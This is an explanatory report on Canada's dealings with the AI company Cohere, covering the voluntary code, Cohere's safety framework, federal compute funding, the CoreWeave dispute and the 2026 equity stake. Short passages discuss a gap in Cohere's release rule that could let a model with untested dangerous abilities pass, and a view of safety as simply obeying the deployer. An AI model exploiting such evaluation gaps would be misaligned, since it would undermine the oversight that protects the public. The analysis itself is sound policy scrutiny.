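# The Canadian Government and Cohere: Funding, Agreements and Safety Commitments

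## What is Cohere, and what safety commitments has it made to the Canadian government?

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can write, summarise and answer questions. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, three former computer science students (University of Toronto, *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*), started it in Toronto in 2019. Gomez is chief executive. AFP reports in *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Cohere makes its models for businesses and governments and pays less attention to consumers.

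Customers can run those models on their own servers or in a private cloud, where Cohere has no access to their data, according to its safety framework (Cohere, 2025). That matters to banks, hospitals and public agencies. The Royal Bank of Canada, for example, uses North, a Cohere platform on which employees build AI agents to automate parts of their work. In June 2025, BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* put Cohere's annual sales at about US$100 million and called it the country's best-funded developer of language models. The same article cited a report that sales were US$350 million below what Cohere had told investors in 2023 to expect by then. Investors nonetheless valued the company at US$6.8 billion two months later.

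The government deals with Cohere mostly through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. François-Philippe Champagne was its minister when Cohere began making safety promises. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence, has handled the relationship since 2025. ISED wrote the code of conduct that Cohere signed and runs the fund that supports Cohere's computing. It also leads the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. BetaKit noted that Gomez was registered to lobby ISED on subjects that included supplying expertise to the institute's team. The officials best placed to press Cohere on safety therefore work in a department that also has a stake in the company's success.

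The main dates are these:

- **27 September 2023:** Champagne launches a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, which Cohere signs.
- **21 May 2024:** Cohere joins an international set of safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- **December 2024:** Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, announces up to C$240 million for Cohere, as recorded in iPhone in Canada's *Feds Sign AI Agreement with Cohere to Modernize Public Services* (2025).
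- **11 February 2025:** Cohere publishes its safety framework.
- **20 March 2025:** The government confirms the C$240 million, the date given in ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* statement.
- **15 June 2025:** Cohere and the government announce a partnership that includes research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
- **19 August 2025:** Two ministers sign a memorandum on AI in the public service, announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).
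- **April 2026:** Cohere announces a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha, as Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*, recalls.
- **29 October 2026:** Prime Minister Mark Carney commits up to C$1.6 billion for a share of the company.

### The voluntary code

Cohere's oldest safety commitment to the Canadian government is the voluntary 2023 code of conduct on advanced generative AI. The code, published by ISED (2023), covers general-purpose systems that produce text, images or other content. It sets out six outcomes and divides the work between developers, who build a system, and managers, who run its operations. Some measures apply only to widely available systems, since more people can misuse them.

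| Outcome | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Set up a risk management framework; share risk information with other firms. *Widely available systems:* use several lines of defence, including outside audits before release | Set up a risk management framework; share risk information with other firms |
| Safety | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use; build safeguards; give later users guidance on appropriate use | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use |
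| Fairness and equity | Check training data for quality and bias; test for biased output before release | No separate measure |
| Transparency | *Widely available systems:* publish capabilities and limits; describe the training data; provide a free way to detect generated content | Label systems that people could mistake for humans |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Keep a database of reported incidents and issue updates | Watch for harmful uses after release; tell the developer or restrict use |
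| Validity and robustness | Test across many tasks; attack the system to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"); assess cyber-security; run benchmarks | *Widely available systems:* assess cyber-security |

Cohere is a developer in these terms, but which of a developer's duties apply depends on the product. On a plain reading, a model that anyone can build on through Cohere's online interface is widely available, so Cohere must arrange an outside audit and describe the training data. Those two duties probably don't apply to a model that a bank runs on its own machines. Cohere also cannot monitor for misuse on servers it has no access to, so the customer has to. If the customer is a federal department, the government would be monitoring its own use of the model.

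ISED's list of signatories gives no dates, but Cohere was on it by March 2025, when the AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* gave a total of 51 organisations. ISED's own page listed 46 in June 2026. The signatories include IBM, Salesforce, BlackBerry, TELUS, the bank CIBC, Mastercard, and the research institutes Mila, Vector and Amii. Many of them use AI more than they build it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic are not on the list, so Cohere is one of the few signatories whose main business is the kind of model the code was written for.

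The code sets no penalty for breaking it, provides for no inspector, and does not require signatories to send ISED proof of compliance. Existing law still applies, and the code mentions the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for the private sector, as an example.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, include the Canadian code among their examples of voluntary AI policy and warn that a company can sign such a code, change nothing and still look responsible. They also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and are easier to align across countries with different legal systems. Champagne defended the code more narrowly, as "a critical bridge" until a binding law took over, in a ministerial statement quoted in Insurance Portal's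 *Canadian artificial intelligence code of conduct is voluntary says minister*.

### What became of the binding law

That law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It was still before Parliament when the code appeared. The Act died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and the bills still pending. The AI Governance Tracker describes the code as the main federal mechanism for AI accountability since then. In July 2025, six months after the Act died, a national contact point filed an entry with the OECD titled *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2025). The entry still presented the measures as coming ahead of binding rules under the Act.

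Solomon, the new minister, did not rush to replace it. According to a BetaKit headline from June 2025, he was wary of overdoing regulation but insisted that Bill C-27 was "not gone". In July 2026 the OECD updated a second entry, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), which still lists the code as a voluntary commitment. The code was meant as a stopgap until Parliament acted, but it has outlasted the bill, and after three years Cohere's commitments under it are still voluntary. General law, such as the privacy statute, binds Cohere like any other company.

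### Has Cohere kept its word?

Cohere's framework describes several practices that match the code. The company says it publishes documentation on its models' capabilities and limits, runs red-teaming exercises, pays outsiders who find security flaws, and has an independent firm try to break into significant new releases before customers get them. This is some evidence that Cohere follows the code, but it comes from the company itself.

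The closest thing to an outside check on Cohere's Canadian commitments is a study of the eight voluntary commitments it also made to the White House in September 2023. These overlap with the Canadian code on red-teaming, public reporting and marking generated content. Wang and colleagues broke the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. Cohere scored about 43%, close to the 45% average for companies that signed in the same month. The average for all 16 companies was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

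Cohere's score of 43 per cent slightly overstates how well it did. It met 13 of 30 indicators, but seven of those were ones that nearly every company met. Four of the seven concern generated audio and images, and many companies passed those simply because they made no such systems. On the other hand, Cohere and ten other companies got zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Two months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence, Cohere stated in its framework that it restricts internal access to unreleased weights, which might have earned it a point. Because the study measured disclosure, a company that took safety measures without publishing them would score the same as one that took none.

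### The Seoul commitments and Cohere's framework

Cohere made a more demanding promise in May 2024, though not to the Canadian government. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Cohere as one of the 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) Each company was to publish a framework defining the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explaining how it would stay below that threshold. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate", which for Cohere means the Canadian government.

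Cohere published its framework in February 2025, and its announcement, *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), links the framework to the Seoul summit. Six other companies that had made the same promise, including Mistral, had not published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the safety group SaferAI, reviewed the field for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Cohere's framework lacks thresholds for catastrophic risk, however, so it is doubtful that it fulfils the promise.

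Cohere deliberately left out of its framework the thresholds that other companies set for dangers such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves. It argues that the research behind these fears is immature. In its view, studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps needed to produce a weapon, and they don't systematically compare a model with an ordinary internet search. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and judges them by where the model is used. For example, it considers the risk of discrimination high, and the harm to applicants serious, when a model summarises job applications for a hiring manager. It considers the risk of the same model writing malware for an employee low, because employers control what staff do with company systems.

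This is reasonable, since most of Cohere's customers are more likely to encounter a biased summary than a bioweapon. But Cohere's rule for releasing models has a gap. Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it launched before, and calls this its bright line. Because the rule compares each model only with its predecessor, a new model could pass despite having a dangerous ability that the old one lacked, as long as no existing test covers that ability and no score falls. The gap widens as models improve, and the federal investment of 2026 is meant to pay for far more advanced ones. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision, by delegation from the chief executive, and no outsider has a veto.

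Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve they examined. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. They applied 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere's lowest score was 5%, for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds. In effect, they reply to Cohere's objection that waiting for solid evidence works when accidents are small and people can learn from them, but that some harms from AI may be too large or too permanent for that. The low scores across the industry show that the criteria are strict. A company may also be more careful in practice than on paper, as Stelling and colleagues concede, but the public can judge only what it has published.

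Cohere's leaders' views have changed little since. In June 2026 Frosst spoke at an AI safety school run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, with Cohere as a sponsor. Romanska (2026) reports in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* that he considers much of the talk of machines escaping their servers unrealistic. He defines safety as a model obeying its preamble, the standing instructions written by whoever deploys it: "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it." A business might forbid hacking, for example, while a national security agency might want it in order to test its own defences. This approach suits customers who know what they are doing, but it gives no protection against a deployer whose instructions are harmful. It also fits poorly with Cohere's framework, which treats preventing harmful output as a goal in its own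 right.

### Work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Cohere's safety promises involve Canadian officials directly only through the institute. ISED leads it, with the National Research Council and researchers brought in through CIFAR. BetaKit reported that under the June 2025 partnership, Cohere and the institute were to study the practical risks of AI and improve the security safeguards on models. BetaKit asked Cohere and the Prime Minister's Office whether the deal included any funding, but received no answer by its deadline.

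Cohere signed a parallel memorandum with Britain at the same time, which gives some idea of how firm such a partnership is. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and has no legal force, and the work it describes "may include exploring research collaborations" with the British institute.

Joint research also differs from testing. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the American safety institute's staff examine their models directly and assess the risks. Cohere's published promises to the Canadian institute are about collaboration and give it no comparable right of access. In its framework, Cohere offers safety institutes its already released models for benchmarks and red-teaming. In 2025, ISED's IT unit was trying out a Cohere model in a tool for summarising parliamentary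 committee meetings, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government*, but the aim was to see whether the tool was useful, not to test the model's safety.

Elsewhere, governments have begun to give company frameworks some legal weight. Stelling and colleagues cite the European Union, where developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code that obliges them to give their frameworks to regulators, and California, where a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to US$1 million. Ottawa's leverage over Cohere is financial. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists continued work with the institute among the company's commitments, and the government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports. Jobs and spending in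 Canada are easy to count, but almost any contact with the institute would meet the commitment to keep working with it, unless the contract defines that commitment more tightly than the announcement did.

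## What did the C$240 million of federal money pay for?

Ottawa's financial leverage over Cohere began with a contribution of up to C$240 million, which helps the company pay for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Cohere buys that compute from CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company that rents out AI chips, at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is a customer of the data centre and did not build it, though ministers have sometimes spoken as if it had.

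### From the strategy to the signed agreement

The government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on 5 December 2024, with C$2 billion to spend over five years. Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) describes the strategy's three parts. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers. Up to C$300 million is for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps Canadian companies buy computing power. The remaining C$700 million is for the AI Compute Challenge, which offers public money to attract private investment in Canadian data centres.

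Cohere received the first award from the Challenge the next day. Speaking to its staff in Toronto, Freeland promised C$240 million "to get an AI data centre built here in Canada", according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The reasoning was that few companies will build an expensive data centre before it has customers. With federal help, Cohere could commit to buying a large amount of computing power and become the anchor tenant, the main customer whose commitment makes a new centre worth building. Freeland called this crowding in private capital, and said that other Canadian start-ups could also use the centre.

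The award came within a day of the strategy becoming public. The Challenge has an application process that gives priority to Canadian projects with a high return on public investment and good sustainability (Government of Canada, 2025). Officials could hardly have compared Cohere's project with its rivals in that time, so they had presumably chosen it before the strategy was public.

The government and Cohere had not settled the details when Freeland announced the size of the federal contribution, three months before the size of the project became public. Their agreement dates from 10 March 2025, and Anita Anand, then the industry minister, announced the final terms on 20 March. *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the two sides had only recently finished negotiating and that the scope of the project had not been public before.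 Reporters named CoreWeave, but neither Freeland's announcement nor Anand's did.

The federal money covers about 33% of the C$725 million project, and Cohere and any private backers are left to fund the other C$485 million. The award also used about 34% of the AI Compute Challenge's budget, leaving C$460 million for other projects.

### Who gets paid in Cambridge

Cohere's project costs C$725 million, and Hemmadi describes it as a purchase of AI compute. The data centre costs much more, and the government called it "multi-billion-dollar". *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025), an article from the magazine The Walrus reposted by Unpublished, conflates the two when it says the federal money supports a C$725 million data centre.

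CoreWeave is a tenant in the data centre, so ISED's description of the facility as "built and operated by CoreWeave" is a simplification. In July 2025 CPP Investments (2025), which manages the Canada Pension Plan's money, announced that it would help finance a 54-megawatt expansion of a data centre in Cambridge. Three companies were developing it as a joint venture and had already leased it long term to a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips. CPP Investments did not name the provider, but Shih (2025) identified it as CoreWeave in *CPP Investments, Deutsche Bank provide financing for JV*. CoStar's *CPP Investments, Deutsche Bank put up $450 million to finance data centre* describes the work as the conversion of a former BlackBerry data centre. Most likely, the joint venture provides the building and CoreWeave installs and runs the computers.

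| Party | Part in the project | Published sum |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Contributes to Cohere's costs | Up to C$240 million |
| Cohere | Buys compute as anchor tenant | C$725 million, including ISED's share |
| CoreWeave | Leases the site and sells compute to Cohere and others | None |
| Related Digital, TowerBrook Capital Partners and Ascent | Develop the building | None |
| CPP Investments and Deutsche Bank | Lend the money for construction | C$225 million each |

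The construction loan is C$450 million, so if the centre really costs several billion dollars, most of that must be for chips and other equipment. Gomez said at the December announcement that the centre would use the latest processors from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. A good part of what Cohere pays CoreWeave therefore probably goes to Nvidia, which is also one of Cohere's investors. Some of the interest on the construction loan goes to Canada's public pension fund.

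### The terms of the contribution

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) lists the agreement publicly as *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*. The entry shows a C$240 million contribution to Cohere Inc., from 10 March 2025 to 30 April 2049. ISED pays the money through the growth stream of the Strategic Innovation Fund, since renamed the Strategic Response Fund. The entry does not mention any shares for the government, whereas the Prime Minister of Canada announced an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in October 2026.

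The project also covers an "annotator workforce". Annotators write sample answers for a language model to learn from, or judge which of its answers is better. This work is a normal part of training, and some of it requires specialists because Cohere sells to banks and hospitals. ISED does not say how the C$725 million is divided between annotators and computing, so it is unclear how much of the federal share goes to each.

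ISED classes the money as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", which means Cohere must repay part of it, but only if certain conditions in the contract are met. A common condition in such contracts is that the company's revenue passes a set level. By contrast, a company never has to repay an ordinary grant, and it must repay an unconditionally repayable contribution whatever happens, as with a loan.

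Suppose, for illustration, that half of the C$240 million became repayable once Cohere's annual sales passed a certain figure. The government would get back C$120 million if Cohere reached that figure and nothing if it never did. With no interest and 2% annual inflation, C$120 million repaid in 2049 would be worth about C$75 million in 2025 money. The government therefore shares the losses if Cohere fails, but its gain is capped if Cohere thrives.

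ISED's entry doesn't include the repayable share, the conditions, a repayment schedule or an interest rate. The 24-year term makes more sense for collecting repayments than for buying compute, since AI chips go out of date within a few years. The entry also doesn't cover what would happen if Cohere changed hands or moved its work abroad, which became a practical question once Cohere announced its merger with Aleph Alpha. Without these terms, outsiders can't calculate the contribution's final cost to taxpayers, which could be anything up to C$240 million.

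### The environmental assessment

A cabinet directive calls for an assessment of how such projects affect the climate, nature and the economy, and ISED has published a short statement of the results. ISED found that the project may indirectly raise greenhouse gas emissions, by an amount that depends on where the data centre gets its energy. Cohere does not run the centre, but its demand for computing may also increase energy and water use. ISED expects no direct harm to biodiversity, because data centres are usually in industrial areas, and no direct effect on Indigenous rights. The benefits it lists include skilled jobs, less reliance on foreign infrastructure, and the possibility that AI will help other industries cut their emissions. It also expects public opinion to be mixed.

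All of this would apply to almost any data centre. The statement contains no estimate of emissions, electricity use or water use, although the site and its capacity are known. At full capacity all year, a 54-megawatt centre would use about 470 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as 50,000 Ontario homes. That is an upper limit for the whole expansion, and Cohere is only one of its users. Most of Ontario's electricity comes from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, so the emissions would be lower than in a province that burns more gas. ISED could have made a rough estimate like this, which would have been more informative to the public than the general remarks.

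### Has the centre opened, and does Cohere train models there?

Freeland and Anand both promised that the centre would come online in 2025, but by that summer the signs were mixed. Soon after Cohere's June partnership with Ottawa, BetaKit's *Cohere looks to capitalize on Montréal’s AI talent with new office* cited a Globe and Mail report that CoreWeave would open in Cambridge the following month. On 31 July, however, CPP Investments announced a loan to build the expansion, and CoStar reported that completion was expected in 2026.

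Baxtel's *Related Digital TOR1*, an industry directory entry, lists the site as fully operational and the expansion as delivered in summer 2025. Delivery may mean only that the landlord has handed over the space, and working computers can follow months later. The reports can all be right if CoreWeave opened part of the site in 2025 while construction continued around it. The centre probably did open at least partly on time, but that conclusion is based on press reports and a directory rather than an announcement from CoreWeave, Cohere or ISED.

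It is also unclear how much ISED has paid. The C$240 million is a maximum, and ISED's grants record shows the value of the agreement but not the payments made under it. These payments should appear in the Public Accounts of Canada, which list each recipient of C$100,000 or more in federal transfers, year by year. Politicians on both sides talk as though Cohere has already received the full amount.

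Whether Cohere trains its models in Cambridge matters more, since that was a main reason for the deal. Frosst told the business news site The Logic that Cohere did not train its models in Canada in early 2025 because it could not get enough computing power there, and had used American infrastructure from companies such as Google instead. Gomez said that the new centre would "allow us to train our next models here in Canada". A senior government official was more careful, telling The Logic's Hemmadi that Cohere would shift "some of that activity" to Canada.

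Cohere has trained models on CoreWeave's machines. CoreWeave's *Cohere Accelerates Training of North, Agentic AI for Enterprise* describes how Cohere used one of the first large clusters of Nvidia's GB200 chips to train models for North, its workplace platform. But CoreWeave does not give the cluster's location and has data centres in the United States, so the training may not have taken place in Cambridge. The contract may not require any training there. The agreement's title covers "training and deployment", and deployment means running finished models for customers. Cohere could conceivably use the centre only for deployment, unless the unpublished terms rule that out.

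In a November 2026 update on its Canadian investments, Cohere listed a deal for computing power with Bell and partnerships with two universities, but did not mention Cambridge or CoreWeave. The omission is curious if Cohere now trains its models at its largest known computing project in Canada, though companies leave things out of press releases for many reasons.

The money was also supposed to benefit other Canadian companies. According to Hemmadi, they can buy computing power at the centre, as any customer can from a commercial cloud. ISED's entry mentions no capacity reserved for them and no cap on the price.

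### The dispute over CoreWeave

Canadian data centre companies objected as soon as they learned where the money was going. Geoff Gordon, chief executive of the Calgary AI cloud company Denvr Dataworks, told The Logic that he was "profoundly disappointed" that federal funding would go to an American company. He called it "ridiculous", a remark the Western Standard later quoted with approval. Gordon has a commercial interest, since Denvr competes with CoreWeave, but his complaint still has merit because a programme with "sovereign" in its name was helping a foreign rival expand in his home market.

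Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP, took up the complaint at the House of Commons ethics committee (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He asked Solomon whether the government had known that the C$240 million would go "straight into the pockets" of a US company. Solomon never answered yes or no. He replied that the investment was in Cohere, which has Canadian jobs, intellectual property and headquarters. When Cooper asked again, Solomon said it was not the government's place to tell chief executives how to run their businesses.

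The government almost certainly knew that a company other than Cohere would supply the computing. Cooper cited a Globe and Mail article from 23 December 2024, eleven weeks before the agreement began, in which an ISED official acknowledged CoreWeave's involvement. ISED's entry gives the purpose of the money as attracting investment from a data centre provider "anchored by Cohere". The senior official told Hemmadi that the government left the choice of supplier to Cohere.

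Cooper overstated the rest of his case. He said that Cohere had handed "the same $240 million" to CoreWeave, but the project also pays for annotators, and nobody has shown that ISED has paid the full amount. CoreWeave also has to supply computing power in return, so the money is not a gift. The arrangement resembles a rent subsidy, where the landlord receives the cash and the tenant gets a home they could not otherwise afford. If Cohere pays the market price, it gets most of the subsidy's benefit. CoreWeave still gains a large, reliable customer and a foothold in Canada, which its Canadian rivals wanted for themselves.

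Cooper also said the money came with "no strings attached", although Cohere may have to repay part of it. He had a stronger point when he asked why the government had not required a Canadian company to build and operate the centre. Solomon gave no reason beyond his reluctance to direct business decisions, which explains little because governments often attach conditions to subsidies. Cooper named eStruxture as a Canadian alternative and said it had built and operated 14 data centres. But eStruxture mainly provides buildings, power and cooling, which the joint venture provides in Cambridge. Denvr, which rents out AI computing, is a closer substitute for CoreWeave, but that does not show it could have supplied a project of this size in 2025.

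Solomon wrongly told the committee that Cohere had "built a data centre here in Canada". ISED names CoreWeave as the builder and operator, and states that Cohere does not operate such facilities. Solomon's claim makes a purchase of services from an American company sound like a Canadian asset. He also said that only the United States, China, France and Canada have companies that develop large language models, which leaves out Germany, where Aleph Alpha is based.

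Cohere and the government have made two better arguments than Solomon's. Frosst said that Cohere picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. That would answer the charge of favouritism, but Cohere has not said who bid or how it judged the bids. CoreWeave had already supplied Cohere with several generations of Nvidia chips, which gave it an advantage over any new supplier. That history may also have been a good reason to choose CoreWeave, since Cohere says early access to the newest chips sped up its training.

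The senior official, whom Hemmadi did not name, argued that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough to persuade a cloud provider to build in Canada. On this view, the deal was a chance to attract foreign investment, and using a foreign provider was part of its purpose. This is a fair reason for choosing Cohere as the anchor tenant, but it does not explain why the provider had to be foreign. The argument also depends on CoreWeave not coming without the subsidy. CPP Investments described demand for large data centres around Toronto as strong, so CoreWeave might have come later or built something smaller without it.

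The same official expected the deal to be a one-off in its size and structure, and said the programme would probably support Canadian companies that supply compute in future, rather than those that buy it. This suggests that the government would rather not repeat the arrangement, which lends the critics some support. Cohere has since found a domestic supplier in Bell. Their deal, for computing on what Cohere calls sovereign Canadian infrastructure, is worth C$309 million, about 43% of the value of the Cambridge project. Canadian companies can evidently now supply Cohere on a large scale. The criticism of CoreWeave depends on whether any of them could have done so in early 2025, when Cohere wanted the newest chips within months, and only the losing bids could show that.

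## How did the government move towards being Cohere's customer and shareholder?

On 19 August 2025, five months after the government agreed to subsidise Cohere's computing, Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, signed a memorandum of understanding about the government's use of Cohere's products. The memorandum was a written statement of intended cooperation. Fourteen months later, the government promised to buy part of the company.

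### The 2025 memorandum

According to the Government of Canada, the memorandum aims to look for ways to use AI in the public service's operations and to build up Canada's ability to sell and export AI. Lightbound hoped it would help make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions".

The memorandum did not oblige the government to buy anything. *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that it was non-binding and that Ottawa had made no financial commitment. Solomon's spokesperson spoke of "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation of its tools", not a purchase.

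The government was already a small customer. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had contracted for Cohere's services, and ISED had built its tool for summarising committee meetings. Gomez told The Logic in July 2025 that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present".

The memorandum appears to have changed little by late 2026. Both of those federal uses began before it, and the commitments Cohere made in return for the government's October 2026 investment cover jobs, computing and research, but not federal purchases. Departments may be buying more than ministers have announced, because they can also get Cohere's tools through Bell, a telecoms company that resells them.

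On 17 December 2025 the same two ministers announced a similar agreement with Coveo, a Montréal company that sells AI search and recommendation software. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation*, the agreement lasts five years, and ISED and Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, are responsible for the work. The Cohere announcement gave no term and listed no responsible departments, so it is harder to tell who should have produced results, or by when.

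### Objections from two academics and a union

Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart, who teach at York and Brock universities, criticized the arrangement in Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine. They argued that because Cohere sells AI, it has a conflict of interest in identifying where and when the public service should use it. A supplier has little reason to tell a department that a simpler form or two more clerks would solve its problem. They also want Canada to keep an experienced public service that is not tied to a for-profit company, especially while the United States is dismantling research institutions and regulators that Canada has relied on.

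Neither the government nor Cohere seems to have answered them directly. The closest reply is Lightbound's statement at the signing, months earlier, that dealing with Canadian companies helps the government understand what the technology can do. That is true, and ministers never said Cohere would make the decisions. But officials who learn about AI mainly from a vendor will tend to focus on problems the vendor can solve. Departments could guard against this by defining the problem first, then comparing Cohere's product with its rivals and with not using AI at all. The government's description of the memorandum includes no such procedure.

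The second objection came from the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union whose members include about 20,000 federal IT workers. PIPSC's *Privatization with a Canadian Flag* argues that taxpayers fund Cohere's development through the C$240 million, "then pay again when Bell sells Cohere's services back to government departments". Bell and Cohere share the revenue from those sales.

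However, the two payments are for different things. The federal contribution helps Cohere pay for compute and annotators, while a department that pays Bell gets the use of finished software. Subsidising a company does not exempt a government from paying for its products. PIPSC would have a better case if it asked why Ottawa did not get a discount in return for the subsidy, since ISED's public entry on the agreement mentions none. Both PIPSC and Policy Options also treat the C$240 million as the price of Cohere's work in the public service, although the memorandum provided no funding.

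Both sets of critics worry about jobs. Tusikov and Haggart expect chatbots to help the government carry out its plan to cut 40,000 positions. PIPSC points to Phoenix, a federal payroll system that was supposed to save money and has cost billions. Neither shows that a Cohere product has replaced a federal worker, but departments that must shrink have an obvious motive to try. The union also complained that the government had not delivered a promised public registry of its AI projects, and that Solomon could not name any when asked. A registry that listed suppliers and costs would settle much of the argument about what the memorandum has led to.

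### From a pledge to a plan for buying shares

In September 2025, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly said at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." She gave economic growth as her reason. Soltys (2025), who reported the speech for BetaKit, remarked that governments are generally bad at picking winners.

Public money was already going into Cohere's shares. That same week, the Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, and Nexxus Capital Management together committed US$100 million at a valuation of about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests pension money for federal employees, was also an investor. Some PIPSC members therefore had a small indirect interest in Cohere's success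 while their union was campaigning against the partnership. The bank and the pension board make their own investment decisions, though, whereas the government itself chose to take the stake announced in 2026.

The government's AI strategy, which Carney and Solomon launched on 4 June 2026, included a C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that would buy shares in promising AI companies. The government might also use a planned C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund, to back "emerging national champions". McIntyre (2026), in *Tech leaders welcome new AI funding but warn against government overreach*, described buying shares directly as a new approach for Ottawa, which usually offers grants or loan-like financing.

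Investors and founders disagreed about the change. Ali Asaria, co-founder of the start-up Transformer Lab, told McIntyre that the public may see AI funding as a way to make founders billionaires unless Canadians share in the gains. Boris Wertz of the investment firm Version One Ventures worried that, because AI financing rounds can come together in weeks, the best companies will raise their money elsewhere if the government moves more slowly, leaving the fund with those that couldn't. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators preferred Ottawa's existing method of adding money to private venture funds, whose managers choose the companies.

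Wertz's worry does not fit Cohere well, since private investors put money into the same round. The government's money also does not appear to have come from the fund he was discussing. The commitment is more than three times the fund's size, and Solomon has said the fund is for small and medium-sized companies, as BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) notes.

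### The commitment of October 2026

Carney announced the investment on 29 October 2026 at the Mila research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a Canada-EU summit. The government committed up to C$1.6 billion, probably its largest equity investment ever in a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). Carney presented it as a purchase that should earn a return rather than as aid, saying that Canada was investing on a "commercial basis", as quoted in BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026).

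The money is part of Cohere's Series E, its latest sale of new shares to investors. Cohere is aiming to raise C$7 billion in total (Cohere, 2026), so the federal government would supply up to 23% of the round. The companies of Schwarz Group, a large German retailer, are leading the round and had earlier committed US$600 million (Dina, 2026, *'Frontier fatalism'*). Nvidia, an existing investor, is also taking part, and Bell's investment arm is investing for the first time. This makes Bell a part-owner of Cohere as well as its reseller and one of its computing suppliers.

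Cohere has completed the first close of the round, the point at which the first group of investors finalises its purchase. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that this included "most of it", but the company declined to say how much investors had committed. It is therefore unclear whether the government has paid anything yet. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, treats the purchase as complete, and Carney said that Canada "now" has a stake. However, the Prime Minister's written announcement calls the investment a "commitment" and "planned", and says the government will make it in stages. The government may have bought a first batch of shares in October, but it probably does not yet own all the shares that C$1.6 billion would buy.

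### How much of Cohere would Canada own?

Trinh reports a valuation of C$36 billion. If the government pays the full C$1.6 billion at that valuation, its share is about 4.4%. Cohere's more exact figure of C$35.7 billion gives 4.5%.

These figures look much higher than the US$20 billion that the Globe and Mail reported in September, when Cohere was still negotiating, mostly because they are in Canadian dollars and include the new money. Bloomberg put the company's value before the round at US$20.5 billion, so the September report was roughly right. Bloomberg also gave the federal commitment as US$1.14 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar. At that rate, Cohere was worth about C$28.8 billion before the round. Adding C$7 billion of new money gives C$35.8 billion, almost exactly Cohere's figure of C$35.7 billion, which therefore assumes that Cohere raises the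 whole C$7 billion.

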